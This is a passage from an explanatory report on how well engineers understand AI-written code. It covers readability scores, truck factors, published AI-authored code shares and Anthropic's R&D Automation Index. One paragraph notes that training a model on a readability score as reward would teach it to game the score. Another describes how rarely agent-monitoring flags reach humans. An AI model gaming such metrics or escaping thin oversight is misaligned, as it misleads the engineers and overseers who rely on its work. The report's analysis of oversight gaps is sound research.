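|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 9 | 327 | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
| Correct answers | 6 | 269 | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 |
| Ratings of how easy the code is | 4 | 203 | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |
| Time and errors combined | 6 | 269 | 0.40 | −0.10 to 0.68 |
| Brain activity | 1 | 12 | 0.00 | −0.20 to 0.20 |

The correlation with time is the best evidence for any of these scores, especially since the time people took to predict an output also agreed well with experts' rankings in the study by Arvan and colleagues. The correlation accounts for about 29% of the variation in time between snippets. Some of that may be due to length, which the correlations don't adjust for, because longer code takes longer to read and usually contains more loops and conditions. Muñoz Barón and colleagues suggest that correctness barely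 changed because people spent longer on the harder snippets until they were sure of their answers. If so, the result is less reassuring for a reviewer with a long queue of changes from an agent than for engineers with plenty of time.

The brain data come from an experiment by Peitek and colleagues, in which 16 students worked out the output of 12 code snippets inside an fMRI scanner. Muñoz Barón and colleagues found no overall link between cognitive complexity and the signal Peitek's team used to estimate concentration. Peitek's team found that higher cyclomatic complexity went with less concentration, the opposite of what one would expect. DepDegree, which counts how far operations depend on earlier values, did better, as did Maurice Halstead's measures, which count the operators and operands in the code. Peitek and colleagues warned that their experiment was small and not designed to test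 metrics, so the results give little reason to prefer one score over another.

### Predicting which of two snippets is harder

De Silva and colleagues suspected that researchers had been asking too much by seeking a score for each snippet of code. A reader may struggle to say whether a function deserves a 3 or a 4, but still know which of two functions is harder. The team therefore trained models to pick the easier of two snippets or rate them equal, using data from Scalabrino's and Buse and Weimer's experiments. They compared these models with others that scored one snippet at a time.

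Each model had to beat the better of two simple baselines, random guessing and always giving the most common answer. Only 48% of the models beat the baseline when predicting average results for single snippets, but 96.8% did when predicting for pairs of snippets. The best pair model predicted which method more readers would fully understand with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.93, compared with 0.36 for the baseline.

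That result looks surprisingly high. Readers answered all three questions correctly in 17.5% of cases. With nine readers per method, each method's average has a standard error of about 13 percentage points from chance alone, which is enough to reverse the order of many pairs. No feature of the code could predict those reversals. De Silva and colleagues kept the test snippets separate from the training snippets, which should prevent the models from memorising answers, but someone needs to repeat the experiment with new code and new readers before a company relies on the result.

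The models predicted individual developers' results less consistently than group averages. That matters little if a company only wants to compare an agent's change with the old version. Most developers in the researchers' survey of 38 practitioners saw value in the predictions, particularly for reviewing or reorganising code. But even a correct comparison doesn't show whether people understand the easier version.

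De Silva and colleagues also asked GPT-5.4, with its reasoning switched off and no training on the task, to choose between code snippets. It beat the baseline at predicting which code people would say they understood, but not at predicting which code they would wrongly think they understood. When the two criteria pointed to different snippets, GPT-5.4 and a second language model chose wrongly in roughly 66% to 77% of cases. The researchers think the models relied on the same surface cues that mislead people.

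### A language model's uncertainty

A language model reads code as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The perplexity of a token is 1 divided by the probability the model gave it. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the average perplexity is

PPL = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n).

If a model assigns three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.01, their perplexities are 2, 2 and 100, and the geometric mean is the cube root of 400, or about 7.4. A high value means the model assigned low probabilities to the code's tokens on average.

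Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2025), in *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?*, tested whether code that is hard for a language model to predict also confuses people. They used "atoms of confusion", which are short, valid code patterns that often mislead programmers. For example, `int R = 3 + V1++;` sets R to 3 plus the old value of V1, then increases V1 by 1. A clearer version does this in two statements. Their EEG and eye-tracking data came from an earlier experiment in which 24 people read snippets from 72 pairs, each with a confusing and a clearer version. About 0.6 seconds after a person looks at something plausible but unexpected, the voltage at the front of the scalp tends to rise. The researchers compared the size of this rise with the highest perplexity that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a language model for code, gave to any token in the relevant part of the snippet.

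The correlation was 0.47 for the confusing snippets and a non-significant 0.05 for the clean ones. *Humans and large language models respond surprisingly similarly to confusing program code* (2025), an announcement by the researchers' university, Saarland University, describes the model as uncertain wherever people got stuck, but a correlation of 0.47 leaves many exceptions.

The researchers then used peaks in perplexity to search for confusing code automatically. They found 46 of the 72 known confusing patterns, or 64%, but also flagged 27 of the 72 clean equivalents. Some of those may not be false alarms, because brain responses to flagged parts of clean snippets also rose with perplexity. The method seems promising for pointing out lines that deserve a second look. It is further from measuring the difficulty of a whole file, and the researchers expect a snippet's average and maximum perplexity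 to become less useful as the code gets longer.

Models also differ in how closely their difficulties match people's. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) used an experiment in which 50 computer science undergraduates predicted the output of short functions. Some functions were original and others were obfuscated, meaning made harder to read without changing what they do. The students got 40% of the original functions right and 31% of the most heavily obfuscated ones. Le and colleagues gave the same tasks to seven small language models. For the four models trained to reason step by step, success on a task correlated with the students' success at 0.30 to 0.47. For the other three, the correlation was 0.10 or less.

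A model's accuracy is no guide to how well it can stand in for students. Phi-4 Mini had the highest correlation with the students, although it solved only 3% to 6% of the tasks. Misleading names reduced the best-performing model's accuracy from 64% to 52%, but the students' accuracy only from 40% to 38%. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) describes one way a name can affect a model's answer. Given a function called `binomialCoefficient`, a model calculated the answer from the familiar formula instead of tracing the code, so it would have missed a mistake in the function.

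### Why AI-written code can score well

Researchers developed most of these scores on code written by people, and the scores may work less well on code written by an agent. *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (2024) asked 390 programmers to judge 120 AI-generated snippets. The programmers and the readability models often both rated short, working code as readable, but overall their ratings had only a limited correlation.

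Xu and colleagues, whom Abdelsalam's team cites, found that perplexity is more uniform in AI-written code than in human-written code. An agent tends to choose tokens to which a language model assigns high probability, so a checker that flags peaks in perplexity may find few in its code. Low perplexity means that a model can predict the code easily, but an engineer could find every line familiar and still not know how the file depends on other files.

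Averages can also hide growth. Suppose a system has 100 functions with an average cognitive complexity of 5, and agents expand it to 1,000 functions with an average of 4. The average has improved, but the total has risen from 500 to 4,000, and the engineers have ten times as many functions to learn. Companies that use these scores should report totals as well as averages, and compare the totals with the number of people available to read the code.

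An agent can lower a score without making the system easier to understand. If it moves the inner loop of `remove_copies` into a separate function, `is_copy`, each function contains one loop with one condition inside it, and the highest cognitive complexity of any function falls from 8 to 3. Many engineers would prefer the new version, though the eye-tracking study of novices described earlier found that a change like this can make code harder to follow. Neither version includes the reason for the 0.8.

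*Assessing Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability* (2024) lists fine-tuning and reinforcement learning among the ways to train models to write code that meets people's expectations of readability. If developers used a readability score as the reward, the model would learn to produce whatever raises the score. Some of the resulting changes would probably help readers, but the score would no longer be independent evidence of that. The developers would need new ratings or comprehension tests from people who had no part in the training.

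An unreliable score can waste effort if people trust it. *The Mind Is a Powerful Place* (2020) warns that displaying unvalidated metrics can lead developers to work on the wrong parts of a program. An agent that automatically rewrites every function that scores above a limit could waste more effort, because each rewrite replaces code that somebody may already have understood.

### The same score for every reader

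In the equation for prediction times given earlier, a score computed from code can at best estimate d, how much a piece of code slows readers in general. It can't estimate p, the difference between one person and another, because the calculation uses no information about the person. Some researchers have added a developer's years of experience, but the result is still a guess about people with similar backgrounds, and a company can't use it to find out whether Ben has read the file.

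The scores are more useful for deciding where to test people. An examiner with time for only three files might choose those with the most deeply nested code, and add `run.py` because other files depend on it. The examiner would still have to test Ana, Ben and Chen to find out what they understand. If Ana left the company, the scores wouldn't change, even though the team would lose what only she knows.

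## Truck factor and code ownership

The truck factor, which some engineers call the bus factor, is the smallest number of people whose departure would leave most of a project without anyone who knows it. Engineers worried about losing such people long before anyone calculated a truck factor. In 1994, an employee of the US standards institute told the mailing list for the Python programming language that the main objection to Python at a recent meeting had been its dependence on its creator, Guido van Rossum.

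Researchers estimate the truck factor from version control, which records who changed each file and when. They assume, without testing anyone, that people who created or often changed a file know it. The author of record is the person version control names as the author of a change, even if an agent wrote it.

### From a change history to a truck factor

Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, described an algorithm with five steps:

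1. List the source files in the latest version, leaving out documentation, images and other people's libraries.
2. Merge the identities of developers who appear under several names or email addresses.
3. Trace the history of each file, including any changes of name.
4. Calculate a degree of authorship for everyone who has changed a file, and use it to name the file's authors.
5. Remove the person who is an author of the most files, then the next, until more than half the files have no author left. The number of people removed is the truck factor.

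The cleaning in the first two steps can change the result greatly. Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Macs, had a truck factor of 250 when the researchers counted the thousands of installation recipes that volunteers had contributed, and 2 when they left the recipes out. *A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code* (2026) uses a simpler bus factor, the number of people who made half of a project's commits (recorded sets of changes). Across 189.9 million projects, merging duplicate identities raised the share with a bus factor of one from 90.15% to 96.48%.

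The degree of authorship of one developer for one file is

DOA = 3.293 + 1.098 FA + 0.164 DL − 0.321 ln(1 + AC).

FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise. DL is the number of changes they have made since, and AC is the number of changes other people have made. *Degree-of-Knowledge* (Fritz, Ou and Murphy, 2009) introduced these three quantities, and the weights come from later research on Java developers.

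Suppose the record names Ana as the creator of `fetch.py`. She has changed it five times since, and Ben has changed it three times. Her score is

3.293 + 1.098 + 0.820 − 0.445 ≈ 4.77.

Ben's score is 3.293 + 0.492 − 0.575 = 3.21. To count as an author, a developer needs a score of at least 3.293 that is also more than 75% of the highest score for the file. Ben meets neither condition, so Ana is the only author. If he had made five changes, his score would be 3.54 and hers 4.64, and both would be authors. A change that corrects a typo raises a developer's score as much as one that rewrites the whole file.

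### Popular projects, and what their developers thought

Avelino's team applied the algorithm to 133 popular projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. The truck factor was 1 in 34% of them and 2 in another 31%. The highest was 57, for the Linux kernel without its device drivers. The researchers then asked developers about the results and analysed the answers from 62 projects.

| Question | Agree | Partly agree | Disagree | Unclear |
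|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are these the project's main developers? | 50% | 29% | 15% | 6% |
| Would the project be in trouble without them? | 39% | 10% | 43% | 8% |

The algorithm was better at finding the main developers than at predicting trouble. Developers from 27 projects disagreed that losing these people would cause trouble, and those from 21 of these projects said others could take over. Two projects had already lost the only person on their list and carried on, although in one, some problems went unsolved for a long time before a volunteer stepped in. A truck factor doesn't measure how quickly a newcomer could learn the system. This omission probably matters more in a company with confidential code than in an open-source project with hundreds of contributors.

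### Ownership and defects

Researchers have also used authorship records to study where defects occur. *Don't Touch My Code!* (Bird, Nagappan and colleagues, 2011) examined the compiled components of Windows Vista and Windows 7. It defined a component's ownership as the share of changes made by its most active contributor. A minor contributor has made less than 5% of the changes, and a major contributor more. If one engineer has made 60 of 100 changes, another 30, and ten others one each, ownership is 60% and the component has two major and ten minor contributors.

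The table gives some of the correlations with failures, which Wilson (2011), in a review also called *Don't Touch My Code!*, reproduces.

| Measure | Vista, before release | Vista, after release | Windows 7, before release | Windows 7, after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of minor contributors | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Ownership | −0.49 | −0.49 | −0.29 | −0.02 |
| Size of the component | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.26 |

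The correlations in the last column are low partly because many Windows 7 components had no reported post-release failures by the time of the analysis. Large components have more contributors and more defects, which could explain some of the other correlations. But components with more minor contributors still had more failures after the researchers controlled for size, complexity and the amount of code changed.

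Later results are less consistent. Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka (2015), in *Code Ownership and Software Quality*, studied individual files in four Microsoft products and counted anyone with less than half of a file's changes as a minor contributor. The correlation between the number of minor contributors and the number of bug fixes was between 0.26 and 0.50. They report that ownership predicted defective files much better than the number of edits did. However, they list the same precision, 0.19, for the edits model in every product release, for both files and directories, which looks like an error.

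Greiler and colleagues report that a study of open-source projects by Foucault and colleagues found no effect of ownership on the quality of individual files. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) reports that the same study confirmed the correlation but found that ownership added little to other measures. *Examining Ownership Models in Software Teams* (2024) studied nine projects at the company Brightsquid and found only a weak link between minor contributors and bugs in all nine, but a strong link between high ownership and better code.

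*Code Ownership* (2024) suggests that the method of counting may explain some of the disagreement. If Ana writes a 300-line file in one commit and Ben then corrects ten words in ten commits, Ben owns 91% of the file by commits, but Ana owns nearly all of it by lines.

None of these researchers tested what the contributors understood. Minor contributors may cause defects because they don't know the component, but a component with many problems may also need help from many people. Greiler and colleagues excluded bug fixes from their ownership figures because they thought fixes had little value for measuring ownership. Excluding them should also reduce the effect of people joining to fix problems, but the results were similar with bug fixes included. Even so, a link between ownership and defects is only indirect evidence that owners understand their code.

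### One team with several truck factors

The table sets the authors of record for the ten-file pipeline beside the results from the coverage matrix.

| File | Author of record | Who passes an unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| `fetch.py` | Ana | Ana |
| `decode.py` | Ana | Ana |
| `language.py` | Ana | Ana and Ben |
| `length.py` | Chen | Chen |
| `blocklist.py` | Ben | Nobody |
| `privacy.py` | Ana | Nobody |
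| `quality.py` | Ben | Nobody |
| `dedup.py` | Ana | Nobody |
| `report.py` | Ben | Nobody |
| `run.py` | Chen | Nobody |

If we assume that authors know their files, all ten files start with someone who knows them. Removing Ana leaves five such files, exactly half, so the algorithm continues. Removing Ben as well leaves two, so the truck factor is 2. If we instead count only people who passed a test on a file, six files have nobody who knows them even before anyone leaves, so the truck factor is 0. Using authorship would almost never give a truck factor of 0, because the person with the highest authorship score for a file nearly always counts as its author, even if they know little about it.

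The figure also depends on how the company records the agent's work. If version control lists the agent as the author of all ten files, a program that counts the agent as a developer gives a truck factor of 1, and a program that excludes it gives 0. Agents' commits are not always easy to detect. The company could also raise the figure to 6 by asking ten employees to merge one file each, even if none of them read the code.

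### The case that AI makes these measures invalid

Brett Wheeler, an independent researcher, regards such problems as fatal. In *The Substrate Collapse* (2026), he argues that the truck factor and related measures all depend on the inference that people who wrote code understand it. For most of the history of software, a person generally had to write code before it could enter a project, and writing it usually forced them to work out how it should behave. Authorship was therefore evidence of understanding, though imperfect.

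When an agent writes a module and Ana merges it, the record is the same whether she studied the code closely, skimmed it or didn't look at it. Wheeler concludes that AI has invalidated the whole family of measures. He also rejects attempts to repair them by subtracting the agent's lines or giving more weight to careful reviews, because the record doesn't show whether Ana understands the code. He doesn't claim that people understand AI-written code badly, or that the truck factor is useless for code people wrote themselves.

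Wheeler is right that a merge doesn't prove that a particular person understands a file, but it doesn't follow that authorship is no longer correlated with understanding, as he also claims. The two are correlated as long as authors of record understand their files more often than other people do. In the invented pipeline, authors pass the test on four of their ten files, while the other engineers pass one of 20 tests. It would still make sense for Chen to ask the author of record first, even though the truck factor of 2 is badly wrong.

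Wheeler's paper makes an argument but presents no new data. The experiments described earlier suggest that the link has weakened but not disappeared. Participants in the fault-finding study by Oertel and colleagues found faults faster in code they had produced with AI than in unseen code. But they had worked on a single short method, and someone who merges thousands of lines unread may learn nothing. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) surveyed 33 students whose agents had written both the specification and the code. Only 27% agreed that the code was truly theirs, and they rated their knowledge of the code lower than anything else they rated.

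Wheeler makes a falsifiable prediction that, among teams that rely heavily on AI, a measure of comprehension will predict how well they resolve new incidents and the truck factor will not. He says nobody can run this experiment until there is a way to measure comprehension across a whole system and team. Researchers could try a small version now by filling in a coverage matrix for several small teams, calculating their truck factors, planting a similar fault in each system and timing the repairs.

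### How good a sign authorship was before AI

The argument assumes that, before AI, having changed a file was a useful sign of knowing it. In *Who Can Maintain this Code?*, Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2018) asked 159 developers of ten systems to rate their knowledge of files they had changed, from 1 (none) to 5 (complete). More than half of the 1,209 ratings were 3 or lower.

The researchers then tried to identify the people with ratings of 4 or 5 from the number of commits, the number of surviving lines or the degree of authorship. They scored each method by the harmonic mean of two shares: the knowledgeable people it identified, and the others it correctly ruled out. If a method said "knows the file" at random with probability p, it would identify a share p and rule out a share 1 − p, for a score of

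2p(1 − p),

which is at most 50%. The three methods scored between 60% and 67% at their best settings. That is better than guessing, but a company that relied on any of them would often be wrong.

The survey left out files that only one person had changed, where authorship may be a better guide to what people know. It also relied on self-ratings, and people often overrate what they know. In an earlier study by Fritz, Murphy and Hill (2007), nineteen professional programmers answered questions about specific code. The results suggested that how often and how recently people had worked with code could indicate what they knew about it, but that the model should also include other factors, such as authorship.

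Authorship records also miss what people learn by reading. In 2009 Fritz and colleagues tracked which parts of the code professional developers selected and edited as they worked. In the previous three months, each developer had created or changed, on average, only 26% of the parts they were actively using. Some developers in the 2018 survey said they knew a file well because they had helped to design it or had recently written code that used it. The link between writing code and knowing it was therefore only moderate even before AI weakened it.

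### Simulating the effect of copied code

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models*, Cury and Avelino (2025) estimated how much AI-generated code could change truck factors. They searched GitHub for source files containing links to ChatGPT conversations and looked for lines in them that exactly matched ChatGPT's code. On average, 39% of the code matched. They then took 24 popular projects, chose between 10% and 50% of each developer's files at random, and removed 39% of the lines the developer had added to those files.

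They assumed that matching lines had been copied from ChatGPT and that developers learn less from copying code than from writing it. The simulation goes further than the second assumption by giving developers no credit for copied lines. It also applies the 39% rate to projects where nobody measured how much code came from AI.

Of the 120 truck factors they calculated, 86 fell, one rose and 33 stayed the same. The median fall was two developers. Linux's truck factor fell from 604 to 564 when half the files were affected. The starting figure of 604 is far above the 2016 figure of 57, mainly because the two studies used different models of expertise and different sets of files. The choice of method can therefore change a truck factor much more than the correction for AI does.

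The size of the fall in individual scores follows almost entirely from the formula they used, in which a developer's expertise includes the term

0.23173 ln(1 + lines added).

Removing 39% of the lines lowers this term by about 0.23173 × ln(1/0.61) ≈ 0.11 for any developer who has added more than a few lines, which is close to the study's median fall of 0.118. The simulation therefore shows how sensitive the formula is, not how much understanding people lost. If an agent had written all 200 lines that the record credits to Ben, removing them would lower his score by about 1.23, more than ten times as much, though he would keep his bonus for creating the file.

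### Possible repairs

**Counting reviews.** Someone who reviews a change may understand it better than the person who merged it. *Exploring the Relationship Between Ownership and Contribution Alignment and Code Technical Debt* (2023) cites a study that recommends including reviews in ownership. That study found more faults after release among developers who had both written and reviewed little. But if a company counted every approval, people could get credit for changes they hadn't read. It could count only reviews in which the reviewer found a fault or asked a question that led to a change. Ben might earn credit for `language.py` that way, although he isn't its author. Reviewers can also paste in an agent's comments, so the company would need to check a few reviews by asking the reviewers about them in person.

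**Accounting for time.** The degree of authorship does not account for time, so Ana would keep her score for a file that nobody had changed in ten years. In the 2018 survey, developers who said they knew a file well had last changed it a median of 71 days earlier, compared with 134 days for the rest. Cury and Avelino's formula subtracts 0.19421 ln(1 + days since the developer's last change). Going from 10 days to a year lowers the score by 0.68, nearly twice the 0.36 that a developer gains for creating the file. This subtraction accounts for forgetting, but not for code that the author of record never understood. In the experiment by Bergh and Vassar, the gap between ChatGPT users and the others was already there at the end of the session.

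**Naming owners.** A company can make a person responsible for each file instead of inferring an owner from the record. When Greiler and colleagues studied Microsoft's Office team, it discouraged individual code ownership but made sure that an expert in the area knew about and approved each change. The engineers they interviewed didn't worry about files they expected many people to change, but did worry about files that unexpectedly had no main contributor. A list of named owners would expose such gaps and give an examiner someone to question. But naming an owner doesn't teach that person the code. If the company names Ben as owner of `privacy.py` but gives him no time to read it, the list will look complete even though nobody knows the file.

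**Testing a sample.** Of these repairs, only tests measure understanding directly. The company could do less testing by including only authors of record and named owners, but it might miss people like Ben who know a file without having written it. Suppose a larger system has 200 files with one author of record each. The company picks 40 files at random, tests their authors, and 16 pass. It estimates that authors understand 40% of the files, with a 95% interval of about 26% to 54%. This result is enough to show that the authorship record overstates what people know, but not whether more than half the files lack an author who understands them. With 100 files and the same pass rate, the interval would narrow to about 33% to 47%. The company could then conclude that more than half do, so its truck factor, counting only authors who pass, is already 0.

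## The share of code and research work done by AI

Outsiders can't calculate a truck factor for a company that keeps its code confidential, but some AI developers publish how much of their code AI writes. The AI-authored share is the fraction of code or other work that a company or researcher credits to AI under a stated counting rule. Readers need to know what the share counts before they can judge whether a rise means that people understand less of what they run.

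### One change, several percentages

Suppose the company decides to admit German pages, and Ben asks the agent to change `language.py`. The agent offers six blocks of code. Ben accepts four, which total 120 lines. He then deletes 40 of those lines, rewrites 20 and keeps 60 unchanged. He writes another 20 lines himself, and a script adds a 100-line table of common German words. The merged change therefore has 200 lines, each 40 characters long. Version control records three commits, and only the first names the agent.

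| Counting rule | Calculation | AI-authored share |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted | 4 / 6 | 67% |
| Characters accepted, out of all accepted or typed | 4,800 / 6,400 | 75% |
| Merged lines without the table, crediting rewritten lines to the agent | 80 / 100 | 80% |
| Merged lines without the table, crediting rewritten lines to Ben | 60 / 100 | 60% |
| All merged lines, crediting only untouched lines to the agent | 60 / 200 | 30% |
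| Commits that name the agent | 1 / 3 | 33% |

The character count includes the 40 lines that Ben deleted, although they never reached the pipeline. If the agent had written the script, the company could also credit it with the table, which would raise the agent's share from 30% to 80%.

An acceptance rate measures the share of a tool's suggestions that developers accept, not the share of code the tool writes. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of Meta's tool CodeCompose, in which developers accepted 22% of its suggestions but the tool produced 8% of the company's code.

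Line counts also don't show who made the decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions with the coding agent Claude Code and found that people typically decided what to do and the agent decided how. Ben's change fits that description, but the line counts don't reflect his decision about what to change.

### The figures that developers publish

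In October 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, and that engineers reviewed and accepted it. Google later reported 50% and then, in 2026, 75%. These are shares of new code, not of all the code the company runs. If a company with a million lines of human-written code adds 100,000 lines and AI writes 75% of them, AI has written only about 7% of the total.

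Anthropic published a higher figure in June 2026. According to *When AI builds itself*, its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company was merging in May, up from low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. The figure counts lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. The company considers it conservative because the attribution has gaps and the remaining lines include automatically generated code. Anthropic's leaders have also estimated 90% or more, but that estimate includes scripts and experimental code. Since counting rules can change the share this much, Google's 75% and Anthropic's 80% don't show which company relies more on AI.

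The share also doesn't measure the total amount of code. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Suppose an engineer went from 100 lines a day to 800, and Claude wrote 80% of the 800. That leaves 160 lines from other sources, more than the engineer's whole output in 2024. So the AI-written share can rise steeply even if people write as much code as before. But they have far more to read, and at 200 lines an hour, 800 lines take four hours a day. Anthropic warns that line counts overstate the gain in productivity, but extra lines take time to read even if they add little.

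### Anthropic's index of research work

Lines of code are a poor measure of research because much of the work is choosing experiments and interpreting results. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The definitions in the table come from Raj's *AI is now building AI* and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The examples are invented, and AL1 and AL2 fall between the first two rows.

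| Level | Division of the work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | People work without AI | Ana tests by herself whether removing near-copies improves a model |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large parts under close human direction | Ana specifies each step, and the agent writes and runs the scripts |
| AL4, "leads" | AI does most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises | Ana asks the question, and the agent designs the experiment, runs it and reports |
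| AL5 | AI works with no person involved | The agent notices the question, tests an answer and changes the pipeline |

By August 2026, Claude led 26% of the measured work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work, including the 26% that Claude led, was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, including Slack messages. It sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, including 378 at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level.

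Using a separate model prevents the investigator from grading its own findings, but two Claude models may make the same mistakes. For example, both might credit Claude with leading a task because it wrote most of the recorded messages, when a person had chosen the approach in an unrecorded conversation. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. Anthropic could check the ratings by selecting tasks at random and asking the people who did them to rate them without seeing Claude's answers.

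The rise can also overstate how much the work has changed, because the 26% counts only work that has crossed a threshold. If 25 of 100 equally weighted tasks move from just below AL4 to just above it, the share rises by 25 points, although little about each task has changed. The share also depends on how tasks are weighted. If AI leads 26 of 100 kinds of task but those kinds take up a tenth of staff time, the share is 26% by kind of task and 10% by staff time. Even so, a rise from almost nothing to a quarter in six months is hard to attribute entirely to these effects, and it fits the growth in Claude's share of the code.

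Outside checks have begun, but the public can see little of the evidence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose a wider set of metrics in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, but according to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the existing evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

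### Finding agents in public code

Researchers can search open-source projects without a company's permission, but they have to infer which changes involved an agent. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched more than 180 million repositories for four kinds of traces of agents.

| Trace | Example | What a search for it misses |
|---|---|---|
| An account belonging to the agent | OpenHands | Agents that work under a developer's account |
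| Text in the commit message | "Generated by Replit" | Commits without the text |
| A tag on the developer's name | "(aider)" | Agents that add no tag |
| A settings or instruction file | `CLAUDE.md` | Which changes the agent made |

A search by account alone found 28,154 commits by Claude Code up to October 2025. Searching commit messages as well raised the total to 850,157, so the account search had found only 3.3% of that total. Robbes and colleagues point out that developers can switch off the traces agents leave in commits, so the true number is unknown.

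Researchers get different results depending on whether they count commits or pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. OpenAI's Codex appeared in more pull requests than any other agent but in almost no commits. Claude Code appeared in the most commits, but counting only pull requests would miss 79% of the projects whose commits showed its use.

These are some of the shares that outside sources give:

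| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Robbes and colleagues | Projects with any trace of an agent, February 2026 | 22.2% to 28.7% |
| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | Pull requests by five agents, to November 2025 | 4.3% |
| The Next Web | Public GitHub commits by Claude Code, 2026 | 4.5% |

The first row comes from 128,018 projects on GitHub. A project counts if it has at least one agent-assisted commit, so the figure measures how widely developers have adopted agents, not how much code the agents wrote. Robbes and colleagues also found that agent-assisted commits were larger than commits by people alone, so the agent-assisted share of commits will tend to understate the agent-assisted share of lines.

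Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, identified 9,428 agent-written pull requests among 220,612 in 489 popular Python projects. They chose projects that had at least one such pull request, so the share in Python projects generally could be lower. But they would also have missed some agent use, because they counted a pull request as human if it came from an ordinary account and contained none of the traces of agents they looked for.

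The last row is the least certain. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* equates the 4.5% with 2.6 million commits a week, which implies about 58 million public commits a week. Anthropic puts all commits on GitHub at 275 million a week by mid-2026, and 2.6 million is less than 1% of that. The larger total may include private projects. Khosravani and Mockus detected only about 320,000 commits a month from all the agents they could trace in commits. These counts cover different dates and repositories, but they differ too much for any of the figures to serve as the AI-authored share of the world's code.

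### Whether a rising share means falling understanding

Let s be the AI-authored share, a the fraction of AI-written code that somebody on the team can explain, and h the same fraction for the rest of the code. The part of the system that somebody can explain is then

s × a + (1 − s) × h.

Suppose a team can explain 50% of the code its AI agent writes and 80% of its other code. If the agent's share of the code rises from 25% to 75%, the share of all its code that the team can explain falls from 72.5% to 57.5%. But if the team also starts studying the agent's changes more carefully and can explain 80% of them, the total rises to 80%. A rising AI share reduces understanding only to the extent that people understand AI-written code less well than other code, and the published shares don't measure that difference.

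The experiments described earlier give some reason to expect such a difference, although its size depended on the test. None of them tracked the share of a company's work done by AI alongside its engineers' test scores.

In Anthropic's analysis of Claude Code sessions, Claude did more work per instruction when the person had greater expertise in the subject. Experts may delegate more because they can describe the task precisely, so a high AI share of the work doesn't necessarily mean that people lack expertise. Still, someone can know the subject without understanding the resulting code. Anthropic also found that some of its staff worry about losing technical competence or becoming less able to supervise Claude's work, though it didn't test whether this had happened.

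People don't always need to read what a machine writes. A compiler produces nearly all the instructions that a processor runs for a compiled program, and engineers seldom read them. They can understand the program from its source code because the programming language defines what each statement means and the compiler has to preserve that meaning. Ana's instruction to "remove near-copies" is much less precise. It doesn't set the threshold at 0.8 or specify which copy to keep, so an agent given the same instruction twice could write programs that keep different pages. Reading the instruction therefore can't replace reading the code. The comparison with compilers would be fairer if Ana's specification and tests settled every behaviour the company cared about.

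Outsiders can't judge how serious the difference is without knowing how much AI-written code people read, tested or could explain. No developer appears to publish a measured share of AI-written code that people reviewed. Pichai's statement that engineers review the code describes a rule, which an engineer can meet by approving a change after a glance. Anthropic says that an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they merge and that human review has become a bottleneck, but it doesn't say what share of the code people review.

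The nearest figures on how much AI work people review come from the monitoring of agents. Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, and passes about 50 of them to people, so roughly one in every one to two million transcripts reaches a person this way. This isn't an estimate of how much code people review, because the system looks for dangerous behaviour and engineers may read the resulting code in the course of their work.

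The AI-written share is more useful as a measure of exposure, meaning how much of a system people had no chance to learn about by writing it. To measure this, a company should count merged lines that someone has to maintain, leave out tables like the one in `language.py`, and report the number of lines as well as the percentage. It could then test engineers on 40 files written mostly by AI and 40 written mostly by people. If they passed the test for 30% of the mostly AI-written files and 70% of the others, the gap would be 40 points, with a 95% interval of about 20 to 60. With a 40-point gap, if mostly AI-written files rose from 50% to 75% of the system, the share of the system engineers understand would fall by about 10 points.

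## Traceability records in safety-critical certification

If engineers can't read all the code an agent writes, their company can at least record what each part is for. Traceability records link each requirement to the design, code and tests that implement it. Companies that make aircraft software have kept these records for decades because regulators want evidence that the software does what it should and nothing else. The records show how well a company has documented its reasons, but people still have to read them to understand the software.

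### From requirement to test

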